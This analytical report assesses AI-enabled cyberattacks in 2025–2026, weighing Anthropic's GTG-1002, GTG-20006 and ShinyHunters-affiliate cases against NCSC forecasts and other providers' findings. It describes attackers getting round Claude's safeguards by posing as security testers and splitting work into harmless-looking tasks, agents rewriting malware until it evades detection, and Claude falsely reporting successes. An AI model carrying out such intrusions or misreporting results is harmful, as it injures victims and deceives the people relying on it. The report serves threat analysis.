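Outsiders could check little in the report. A critic in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, whereas an advisory on Chinese state-sponsored espionage from CISA and its foreign partners had detailed ones. Anthropic had notified organisations it knew were affected, but any victims it had missed could not use the report to check whether they had been compromised.

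Anthropic also did not explain why it blamed China. The full report stated the attribution as a fact, while the public summary called it an assessment made "with high confidence" but gave no further evidence. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that Anthropic did not name any of the targets either. A commentator in SC Media said that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution, but accepted that it might still be right. China denied the accusation, but this is weak evidence because a government would probably deny such an operation whether or not it was responsible.

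Anthropic based the percentage on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish its calculation or define a unit of tactical work. The SC Media commentator questioned the balance between Claude's autonomy and the need for people to validate its results. If the attackers spent a lot of time checking Claude's fabricated results outside Claude, the logs would not show that work, and Anthropic's estimate of the human share would be too low.

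The same commentator put the success rate at roughly 10% to 17%, taking a "handful" to mean about three to five of the 30 targets. A low rate could mean that the defences worked, that the AI-driven method was weak, or that such rates are normal for espionage against well-protected organisations. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often human teams succeed against similar targets.

Anthropic first wrote in its summary that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The day after publication, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate lower by a factor of hundreds or more. The lower rate still suggests automation, because nobody could type several prompts every second.

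Unlike the sceptics, Uren (2025) took the case seriously in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* and saw a real benefit in speed and scale for malicious actors. A spy agency would gain a lot even if Claude did only half of the work, so this view doesn't depend on the 80% to 90% figure being exact.

Anthropic was in the best position to know that the attackers used Claude heavily, because they did so on its own service. Identifying them as Chinese state hackers probably required evidence beyond Claude's logs, so the missing explanation weakens the attribution more than it weakens the account of what Claude did.

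By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing much more information that others could check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise for several attackers, such as the internet addresses they used and the places where they stored stolen data. It also gives some reasons for its attributions. For one Chinese-speaking espionage group, Anthropic named the city where the members probably live and identified two as undergraduates at a university in the same province. These changes answer the critics' general complaint about how the company reports cases. But the new indicators are for other attackers, so an organisation cannot use them to check whether GTG-1002 broke into its systems in 2025.

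### GTG-20006: Russian espionage, September 2026

The first cyber case in the September report is a spy operation against Ukraine and its supporters. Anthropic linked the group behind it, GTG-20006, to Russia because one operator spoke Russian and the group's methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. It said this was consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

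The group used AI from its first research on a target through to sorting the stolen data. Its most unusual system monitored the group's own malware. When a security product began to detect one of the programs, AI agents rewrote and rebuilt that program until the product no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. Defenders normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to spend time making new ones. If a model can do that work in the background, the delay may almost disappear. Anthropic claimed only that attackers could outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory".

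Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. They included ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The confirmed thefts were serious:

- the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components
- the complete development software for a drone's vision system
- email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office
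- more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations. That is a stronger claim than Anthropic made, because Anthropic's total includes organisations that appeared in the group's plans.

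The human role varied within the same operation, so no single label for the level of autonomy would fit the whole case. Anthropic wrote that people mostly stepped in to refine the instructions behind the automated workflows. Elsewhere in the report, it used GTG-20006 as an example of an attacker who directed Claude to carry out operations while a human made each targeting decision. Some scheduled tasks, such as renewing stolen access, ran without human involvement.

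Microsoft's reporting supports part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic says the group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used this access to redirect guests to pages that delivered malware. Microsoft (2026) had described the same technique in July 2026, calling it CaptiveCrunch, and attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic cites Microsoft's report and links the technique to GTG-20006.

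The technical details also match. Anthropic lists a malicious program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware disguised as "Cloud Sync Service" on victims' computers. Both companies describe malware that stops the victim's security software from updating. Microsoft's indicators of compromise include four web domains, six internet addresses and the fingerprints of two malicious files. The security company ReliaQuest reported part of the activity on 23 July, eight days before Microsoft did.

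Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so Microsoft and Anthropic did not work entirely separately. Some of what Microsoft knew about the hackers' use of AI may have come from those two companies. Its evidence about infected devices and hotel networks is more likely to be its own.

The two reports show that malware analysts and AI providers see different evidence. Microsoft analyzed a password-stealing program but could only suggest, from the style of the code and its comments, that the author "might have" used AI to write it. A provider can see its model writing the code but may not know how many hotel guests later installed it. A case with both kinds of evidence is much better supported than GTG-1002, for which Anthropic published only its own account.

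### GTG-50014: the ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding payment not to leak it. Anthropic used the label GTG-50014 for several groups of attackers that it suspected were ShinyHunters affiliates. The groups used different tools and seemed to work separately, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to the same operation. The case therefore covers many intrusions.

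Most of the intrusions began with stolen passwords or access codes, which the attackers collected in bulk. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for secrets developers had left there by mistake. The attackers tested what they found, used the working codes to get into companies, and immediately looked for customer data.

Several of the victims were software companies that hold data for other businesses, so one break-in could affect many organisations:

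- From one software provider, the attackers took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, which keep users logged in, from over 40 corporate environments in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of the work.
- In a separate breach of a software company, they extracted data from thousands of its customer organisations.
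- From a technology provider, they stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay.
- In another intrusion, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

The operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as getting useful data with a particular password, and let it work out the steps. In many cases the operator may not have understood the victim's systems at all. Anthropic acknowledged that criminals searched the internet for exposed passwords long before they had AI. It thinks AI reduced the effort needed to make sense of each unfamiliar network, which used to limit how many victims one person could handle.

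The attackers also stole their victims' API keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic stressed that the attackers took the keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

Some of the most frightening details have the weakest support. At an airline, the attackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic did not report that they copied all of the records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but criminals seeking a ransom have a reason to exaggerate such a threat. By contrast, the 34-hour and three-hour figures describe the sequence of an operation, which timestamped logs should record well.

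### Assistant or operator: OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

In all four cases, Anthropic says the AI itself carried out parts of the attack. The other companies' accounts vary, partly because the companies wrote them at different times and from different evidence.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. It came out a month before Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case, so it is poor evidence about what attackers could do by late 2026. OpenAI's October 2026 report does not update this finding because it covers Russian and Iranian propaganda, not intrusions (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

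Google's description of how attackers use AI changed within a year. In February 2026, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, which presents AI as an assistant. In September, Google's threat analysts described a criminal who had used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose. Even so, Google wrote that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security.

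On 16 November, Google's blog post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced, "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." The finding behind this was narrower. On an exposed server, Google's researchers had discovered a system called exploit_agent, which used several AI models to study software updates, find flaws, write exploits and run them without a human. Google had never before seen attackers fully automate those stages, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Google still distinguished this from an attack that is autonomous from beginning to end.

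Google's position need not have changed in the ten weeks between the September statement and the November headline. Both are consistent with AI running some stages alone while people still run the attack as a whole. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, also played down the novelty of the methods. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, he said that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but with much greater speed and scale.

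Google's evidence is broader than what Anthropic gets from Claude alone. Google's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on misuse of Gemini and on investigations by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organisations hire to investigate intrusions. This lets Google's analysts find attackers who never used a Google model. Their sample still isn't representative, because Mandiant sees only the victims who notice an intrusion and ask for its help.

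Microsoft's account of CaptiveCrunch falls between the two descriptions. Microsoft reported that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, but did not describe a model running them. Much of the report concerns a control panel where human operators could choose victims' computers, request screenshots and download files. Microsoft mainly examined the malware and the attackers' infrastructure, so it may have seen less of the AI than Anthropic did.

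### Which cases the companies choose to publish

Anthropic wrote that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse", but the most notable and novel activity it had identified. This limits what readers can conclude from the totals. For example, Anthropic reported that AI carried out or coordinated the attack in a majority of the operations it described. Because of this selection, the proportion among all people who misuse Claude could be far smaller.

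The same caveat applies to Anthropic's claim that the method used by GTG-1002 had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". The 2026 cases show that state spies, criminals and a lone hacktivist had each used AI agents in serious attacks, but not that this had become normal for any of those groups.

Providers detect and publish only some cases, so their reports can omit serious attacks as well as make them seem more common than they are. A careful attacker may never trigger a classifier, and a company may keep a case private to protect a victim or a police investigation. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. It attributed this partly to stronger safeguards on Mythos. The finding is reassuring if Anthropic's detection is reliable, but the company would also have found nothing if it had missed an attack.

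The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic ended its GTG-1002 report by urging security teams to use AI for defence, and Google promoted its own AI security product alongside its November findings. Dramatic accounts of AI-enabled attacks strengthen the case for using AI in defence. But companies are embarrassed to admit that criminals used their models to rob hospitals or spy on governments, so the commercial incentives do not all favour exaggeration. These incentives are a good reason to rely more on details that others can check, such as Microsoft's file fingerprints, than on words like "unprecedented".

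## Whether AI can run an attack by itself

In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027" and wrote that skilled people would need to stay involved. Six months later Anthropic reported that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Anthropic believed the campaign was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

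The NCSC was judging whether attackers could do without people altogether, while Anthropic was estimating how much of the work they had handed over to AI. An attacker can hand over nearly all of the work and still depend on people for the rest, so Anthropic's estimate doesn't show that the NCSC's forecast failed within months, though it may seem to.

### Four measures of autonomy

"Autonomy" can refer to several different quantities:

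| Measure | Question | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions | How much of the work did the AI do? | 80% to 90% of tactical work |
| Share of working time | How long did people work, compared with the AI? | Minutes against hours |
| Human decisions | How often did the attack wait for a person? | Perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign |
| Ability to finish alone | Could the AI have completed the attack with nobody there? | Unknown |

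An attack can score high on one measure and low on another. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread without human help once released since the 1980s. A worm is fully autonomous on the last measure, even though it only follows fixed instructions. This may be why the NCSC limited its judgement to "advanced" attacks, a term it did not define.

Anthropic's headline figure is the share of actions that Claude performed. Its main evidence was the speed and volume of requests, but it also noted that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files and not explaining things to a human reader. The speed shows that a program was sending the requests, but not who decided what to do next, since the attackers could have planned much of the sequence in advance. Their program kept track of each attack and moved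 it from one stage to the next, so ordinary software helped run the campaign.

Anthropic also estimated that people contributed 10% to 20% of "total effort", which includes strategic choices as well as the tactical work covered by the 80% to 90% figure. If people did 10% to 20% of everything, including all the strategy, Claude's share of the tactical work alone should be higher than 80% to 90%. Both figures are probably rough estimates of the same division of work, so small differences between them mean little.

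### Human time in the GTG-1002 campaign

In the first of Anthropic's two timed examples, the break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The human share of the combined time is smallest when the shortest review goes with the longest job:

2 ÷ (240 + 2) = 0.8%

It is largest when the longest review goes with the shortest job:

10 ÷ (60 + 10) = 14.3%

For the database example, with two to six hours of work and five to twenty minutes of review, the same calculation gives 1.4% to 14.3%. The true shares probably lie well inside these ranges, because longer jobs tend to produce more to review. Pairing the shortest job with the shortest review, and the longest job with the longest review, gives about 3% to 4% for the break-in and 4% to 5% for the database.

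These shares leave out the time the attackers spent building their program, choosing targets and checking results outside Claude. They still show why the method appeals to attackers, since one operator can supervise many jobs. If reviews never overlapped, an operator who did nothing else could keep seven one-hour jobs running with ten-minute reviews, or 121 four-hour jobs with two-minute reviews. Real operators would fall short of these limits, but a small team could plausibly supervise attacks on about 30 organisations, the number GTG-1002 targeted.

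Someone who spends little time on a task can still make its most important decisions. Police might spend four hours preparing a search warrant application that a judge reads in ten minutes, but they can't enter the house without the judge's signature. In the break-in example, Claude had a tested exploit ready but used it only after the operator approved. The operator also gave later approvals for stolen passwords and data, so a person could have stopped the attack at each of its main turning points.

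But some approvals gave people less control than others. In the database example, the operator's review came only after Claude had logged in with a stolen password, copied out password data, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results. The operator could still decide what to keep, but much of the harm had already happened.

### Whether the attackers needed people

The NCSC wrote that skilled people would *need* to remain in the loop. The approvals in GTG-1002 show that people stayed involved, but not that the attack would have failed without them. Spies have good reasons to want to control a break-in at a foreign government agency, such as the risk of exposure. If the attackers required approval only out of caution, they could have removed the requirement by changing a few lines of their program.

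Claude's false claims of success are better evidence for the NCSC's view, because the attackers did not choose them and had to check its results. But a program can catch some of these mistakes. It can test a password by trying to log in, and the attackers already tested exploits automatically by having the targeted system send a signal back. Checking whether a document is secret or merely looks secret is harder to automate. The need for people therefore depends partly on the attacker's goal, because a criminal who wants working passwords can automate more of the checking than a spy who wants valuable intelligence.

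The attackers also had to get round Claude's safeguards, which is partly why they posed as security testers and gave it tasks that looked harmless in isolation. An attacker using a model without safeguards could skip this work. So some of the human effort in GTG-1002 went into getting round safeguards, and is little evidence of whether a model can run an attack alone.

### How well the NCSC's 2025 description fits

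The 2025 assessment described "human-machine teaming", in which skilled attackers automate parts of an operation but stay involved. This is a fair description of GTG-1002. The NCSC also rated it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers would be using AI automation to work at larger scale, and GTG-1002 was already doing so in 2025.

The NCSC's assessment matches the case reports less closely on how much attackers would automate. The NCSC expected them to "continue to experiment with automation of elements of the attack chain", such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By September 2025, one group had gone beyond experiments and was using Claude for most of the work at nearly every stage of live operations. Claude could resume an operation after several days without a person reconstructing what had happened.

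The NCSC's sentence is still literally true, because someone who automates almost every stage has automated elements of the attack chain. But a security manager who read it in May 2025 would probably have prepared for attackers with a few automated tools, and would have had less reason to expect a system that worked through a whole network with short pauses for approval.

### The cases Anthropic published in September 2026

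Ten months after the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations in its new report. It said people were still involved "by setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration". This description omits the approvals in the middle of the attack, for breaking in and for using stolen passwords. If attackers had stopped requiring those approvals, that would be a substantial step towards full automation.

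However, Anthropic did not count the human decisions in each case, and its more detailed accounts are less clear-cut than its general description. In the Russian espionage case, GTG-20006, AI ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks "under the actor's direction". The general description may leave out some human approvals.

We also can't compare the "majority" with the 80% to 90% from 2025, because the older figure is a share of the work within one campaign, while the newer one is the share of operations in which AI played a certain kind of role. An operation might qualify even if people made many of the decisions.

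The phrase "in the loop" has also become unreliable. In November 2025, Anthropic used it to distinguish earlier attacks from GTG-1002. In September 2026, Anthropic used it for people who chose targets and reviewed stolen data. By that standard, the GTG-1002 operators were in the loop too. The NCSC did not specify how much human involvement it meant, so almost any human role could fit its prediction.

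The strongest new example of automation is the GTG-20006 system that rewrote malware whenever security software detected it, though the system automated only one part of the operation. Rewriting malware this way suits automation because the security software either detects the malware or does not, so nobody has to judge the result. In 2025, the NCSC had listed "rapid changes to malware" to avoid detection among the things attackers would try to automate.

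Another case shows why speed is weak evidence of autonomy. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates copied roughly one set of sign-in tokens a minute in a 34-hour theft that Anthropic credited almost entirely to AI agents. But an ordinary script can copy tokens that fast once someone has found them. The AI's contribution matters more if it worked out how to reach the tokens, and Anthropic did not say how much of that work the AI did.

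The amount of damage is no better a guide to how autonomously the AI acted. A separate breach by suspected affiliates exposed thousands of organisations, against about 200 in that operation, but seems to have involved less autonomy. Anthropic described Claude's role in the separate breach as mainly helping the attacker understand the company's systems, create access tokens and build tools for copying data in bulk.

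### What the NCSC said in November 2026

The NCSC's third assessment, which covers the period to 2028, gave the NCSC a chance to update the automation judgement. The main accounts of its launch don't show whether the NCSC repeated, revised or dropped that judgement. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* and techUK all covered the ransomware forecast, but none mentioned fully automated attacks.

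The ransomware forecast is not even indirect evidence of whether AI can run an attack by itself, because AI-powered malware could feature in an attack that people plan and run from beginning to end.

The NCSC addressed the subject more directly three weeks later, in a blog post about "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that it can plan steps, examine the results and adapt. Security testers originally used them to look for weaknesses in systems they had permission to test. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving the frameworks. The NCSC was now telling organisations how to defend against widely available tools for automating attacks, 18 months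 after it had described attackers as experimenting with automation.

The post supports Anthropic's claim that the GTG-1002 method had spread. PentAGI, one of the frameworks the NCSC named, is also Anthropic's example of a publicly available program that reproduces much of the GTG-1002 set-up.

But the NCSC still described people as part of the threat. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that the agency identified the emerging threat as a combination of human attackers, AI models and frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* called the programs "autonomous offensive frameworks", which suggests more independence than the NCSC's word "agentic".

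The attacks also seem fairly simple. They rely on weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems, and the NCSC considers them noisy and easy to detect. Some of them may well run from start to finish without a person, but that would not contradict the 2025 judgement, which concerned only advanced attacks.

### Scoring "unlikely to 2027"

None of the best-documented cases up to early December 2026 clearly meets all the conditions in the NCSC's judgement. GTG-1002 covered most of the attack chain against important targets, but people approved its main steps. The simpler attacks that use agentic frameworks may need fewer approvals, but they are not advanced. Google also did not consider exploit_agent, the system it found on an exposed server, to be an autonomous attack from beginning to end.

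The NCSC wrote that the *development* of such attacks was unlikely, which could refer to carrying one out or to building a system that could. The judgement is harder to defend on the second reading, which would include laboratory tests. In a UK government test in late 2026, AI models broke into a simulated, well-protected network "without human help", though the NCSC cautioned that this did not show they could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The first reading is more natural because the NCSC was assessing the threat from real attackers, and on that reading the judgement has held so far.

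That would not make it an especially good forecast. One common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. For "unlikely" we can use 30%, the middle of its range:

| Forecast | Score if no such attack happens | Score if one happens |
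|---|---|---|
| 5% ("remote chance") | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 30% ("unlikely") | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% (even odds) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the period ends without such an attack, the NCSC will have done better than someone who gave even odds, but worse than someone who dismissed the possibility. If an attack happens, whoever dismissed it will have done much worse than the NCSC. A single result can't show which of them had the better judgement. The period may have another year to run, depending on what the NCSC meant by "to 2027".

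The next sentence of the assessment is easier to disprove, because the NCSC stated without any probability that skilled people would need to remain in the loop. Suppose someone gives an AI system the name of a well-defended company. The system finds a way in, moves through the network without alerting the security team and copies out valuable data, and nobody approves its steps or corrects its mistakes. One such attack within the forecast period would disprove the sentence, but it would only be evidence against the "unlikely" rating. The case should count even if a person chose the target, because the system would still have carried out the attack by itself.

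Provider case reports are much better at showing that an attack was not fully autonomous than at showing that it was. A provider's logs can show that a person intervened through the model, but they cannot rule out intervention by other means. To do that, investigators would probably need the victim's records and the server from which the attacker ran the system.

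## Who gains from AI, and at which stage of an attack

AI may change who can carry out an advanced attack and which parts of the work are hard, even if it can't yet run one alone. The NCSC and Anthropic seem to disagree about both, but they largely agree that AI has not created new ways to attack.

### What "sophisticated" means

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that in the near term "only highly capable state actors" with enough money, training data and expertise would "harness the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations". It expected novices to gain too, but "from a low base" and in opportunistic or disruptive attacks. In September 2026 Anthropic used the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

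The two statements set different standards. The NCSC didn't define "advanced", but the attackers it expected to get better at finding zero-days were those who could fine-tune models or build their own. "Full potential" is also a very high standard, and an attacker could do great damage with an ordinary commercial model without reaching it.

Anthropic's standard for a sophisticated attack is closer to how much skilled labour the attack would once have needed. Its examples were a hacktivist, some financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator, who each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic wrote that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Breaking into 50 companies with stolen passwords could therefore count as sophisticated by Anthropic's standard but opportunistic by the NCSC's.

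Anthropic's examples are better evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it makes up for a lack of skill. The state espionage operator is the kind of attacker the NCSC expected to gain most. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes two Chinese undergraduates who ran "agent swarms" against roughly fifty organisations and took citizen records from a government agency. Two people could hardly have attacked so many targets by hand, but these two may already have been skilled hackers, as some undergraduates are. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates left a server address and several access codes exposed, but experienced criminals make careless mistakes too, so this is weak evidence that the affiliate lacked skill.

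During 2026 NCSC officials continued to link the most serious uses of AI to capable attackers. In May the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that AI tools made large-scale exploitation more likely when used "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. In November Richard Horne described China as "best positioned" to use AI against the UK's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

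The NCSC's guidance on agentic hacking frameworks, also from November, suggests the opposite for simpler attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that attackers had adopted the frameworks rapidly and could run them at low cost, often with open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Some of the frameworks are free to download, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The security company Infrawatch found such frameworks on 8,105 internet hosts, some of which presumably belong to legitimate testers.

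The NCSC supports the claim that weaker attackers can now get useful AI tools, but not the broader claim that they can match the best state hackers. Its 2025 wording still seems to understate the consequences. The ShinyHunters affiliates were opportunists, yet they took more than a terabyte of data from one company.

### Software flaws or the whole attack chain

The NCSC's 2025 assessment identified "vulnerability research and exploit development" as the area of the "most significant AI cyber development". Anthropic acknowledged that AI might produce exploits at scale, but wrote that the risk was "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", meaning the stages of an attack.

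The two differ partly because the NCSC was forecasting the most important development up to 2027, while Anthropic was explaining the harm it had seen in recent cases. A new ability to find flaws could be the most important advance for a year or two before criminals made much use of it. The NCSC also defined this kind of research broadly, to include flaws in "configuration" as well as code. An AI agent that finds a badly configured server and gets in would fit the definition, even if the software has no bug.

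UK government officials also differed on the question. At a London event in October 2025, Whitehouse said the most under-appreciated threat was AI becoming very effective at revealing vulnerabilities, faster than organisations could deal with them. Ben Dewar-Powell, chief information security officer at the AI Security Institute, instead stressed "the automation of the entire kill chain", according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. He thought campaigns that had taken weeks could take hours and run in parallel. Anthropic wrote something very similar eleven months later.

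NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) also focuses on vulnerabilities, with guidance for network defenders on the growing risk from those that advanced models discover.

The agentic frameworks fit Anthropic's emphasis better, because attackers use them mainly against weak passwords and configuration mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine paraphrases the NCSC as saying that the frameworks are "not exploiting novel or even known vulnerabilities". Many of Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases also began with stolen passwords.

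In its note on Anthropic's banned accounts, Mishcon de Reya described vulnerability exploitation as the leading way into victims' systems. Any improvement in finding software flaws is therefore valuable to attackers, though this doesn't show that they are already using AI to find them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker take over a server without a password.

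Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that when PHP runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and jumps to its clean-up code. If it was halfway through building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats the incomplete data as complete. An attacker who sends carefully chosen content can use this bug to run their own code, but needs to know the server's exact PHP version and build.

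PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years but had not considered it urgent. AI mainly helped turn it into a working attack. The security company Calif built exploits in early August using both AI tools and human expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the flaws independently, also with AI. A Calif researcher warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", which is consistent with Whitehouse's point about skilled users.

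Wiz claimed that one researcher had done in a week what would previously have taken "a world-class team months of work", as quoted in Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web*. The months are a guess, because no such team had tried and Wiz could time only the researcher's week. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) is more specific about what the AI did, which included studying the memory errors, refining the exploits and testing the fixes.

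All of these people were researchers trying to get the flaws fixed. The evidence about attackers is separate:

- Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempted attacks about four days before the flaws became public, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Mint reported that Amazon did not know how the attackers had learned of them.
- The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after disclosure, and later millions, The Vanguard USA reported.
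- CISA added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, but named no victims.
- A researcher recorded attackers running code on decoy servers, and OffSeq (2026) reported confirmed compromises of devices made by Palo Alto Networks.

None of this shows that the attackers used AI. Ordinary software can send millions of requests, and attackers can study a public fix to work out what it repairs. The early attempts are the strongest hint of AI use, because several research teams had found the flaws within months and attackers with similar models might have done the same, but a leak would explain those attempts just as well.

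Something similar had happened in July with a flaw called wp2shell. Searchlight Cyber says its researcher, who found the flaw, used an OpenAI model to discover the exploit. Attackers began using it after the fix came out.

At the NCSC's November launch, Horne cited PHP2Shell as his best recent example of the danger from long-neglected weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC had issued 110,000 notifications and alerts to UK organisations about the flaws. An organisation can receive a warning because it runs a vulnerable server, whether or not anyone has attacked it, and may receive more than one. The figure therefore indicates how much work a single discovery can create for defenders, but it doesn't measure how many break-ins followed.

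PHP2Shell is good evidence for the NCSC's 2025 judgement that AI would matter most in finding and exploiting flaws, but much weaker evidence that attackers have already gained this ability. It has little bearing on Anthropic's claim, which is mostly about other stages of an attack.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's best evidence on attackers' skill and the stages at which they use AI comes from 832 banned accounts, a broader sample than its case reports. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers those accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 that had enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques.

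The researchers summarised what each account had done, then matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK has 14 "tactics", which are aims such as lateral movement, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations. An observation means that someone used Claude for a technique, not that an attack succeeded.

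| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. Writing malware was far more common than moving through a network, which doesn't match what either the agencies or the providers emphasize very well. Data collection is a late stage of an attack, but some accounts may have been counted there because they asked Claude to write a program that steals files, rather than because Claude took files from a live victim.

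The researchers reported a "subtle directional shift" towards later stages. Between the first and second halves of the year, searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. But they wrote that the concentration on early stages remained stable throughout the year. Up to March 2026, the wider sample therefore only modestly supports Anthropic's later claim that the risk is greater across the whole chain. Anthropic made that claim in a report based on unusually notable cases.

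The most quoted finding is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

The score adds its three parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was absent. Someone who used Claude to build working malware but had no known victim would then appear harmless. The drawback is that a high score marks an account as worrying without showing that its owner did much damage. The risk categories can also exaggerate a change. Most accounts were low risk in the first half and medium risk in the second, so many of them may have crossed the boundary with only a small change in score.

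On skill, the researchers found a correlation of just 0.28 between an attacker's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other:

0.28² ≈ 0.08

Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in the other parts of the score. This supports Anthropic's claim that skill has become a poor guide to risk, at least among the people Anthropic catches. It doesn't show that unskilled attackers can now do everything skilled ones can. If the most skilled attackers usually avoid detection, the sample is missing many of the people who would have made the correlation stronger.

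The researchers also saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using Claude during live operations, not just to prepare for them. This is closer to the claim in Anthropic's September heading, but the researchers did not publish a count.

### Why 56% is not a rate for attackers in general

An attacker appears in this sample only after using AI, choosing Claude, getting caught and leaving a detailed enough record.

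Suppose 5,000 attackers used AI in a six-month period and 800 of them ended up in Anthropic's sample. If 56% of the 800 were at medium risk or above, that would be 448 people. Because we would know nothing about the other 4,200, the share among all 5,000 could be anywhere from 9% (if none of the 4,200 were at medium risk or above) to 93% (if all of them were).

The rise from 33% to 56% has a similar weakness. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to it. We can work out how much better detection would have to be to explain the whole rise, using their more exact figures of 33.5% and 56.1%:

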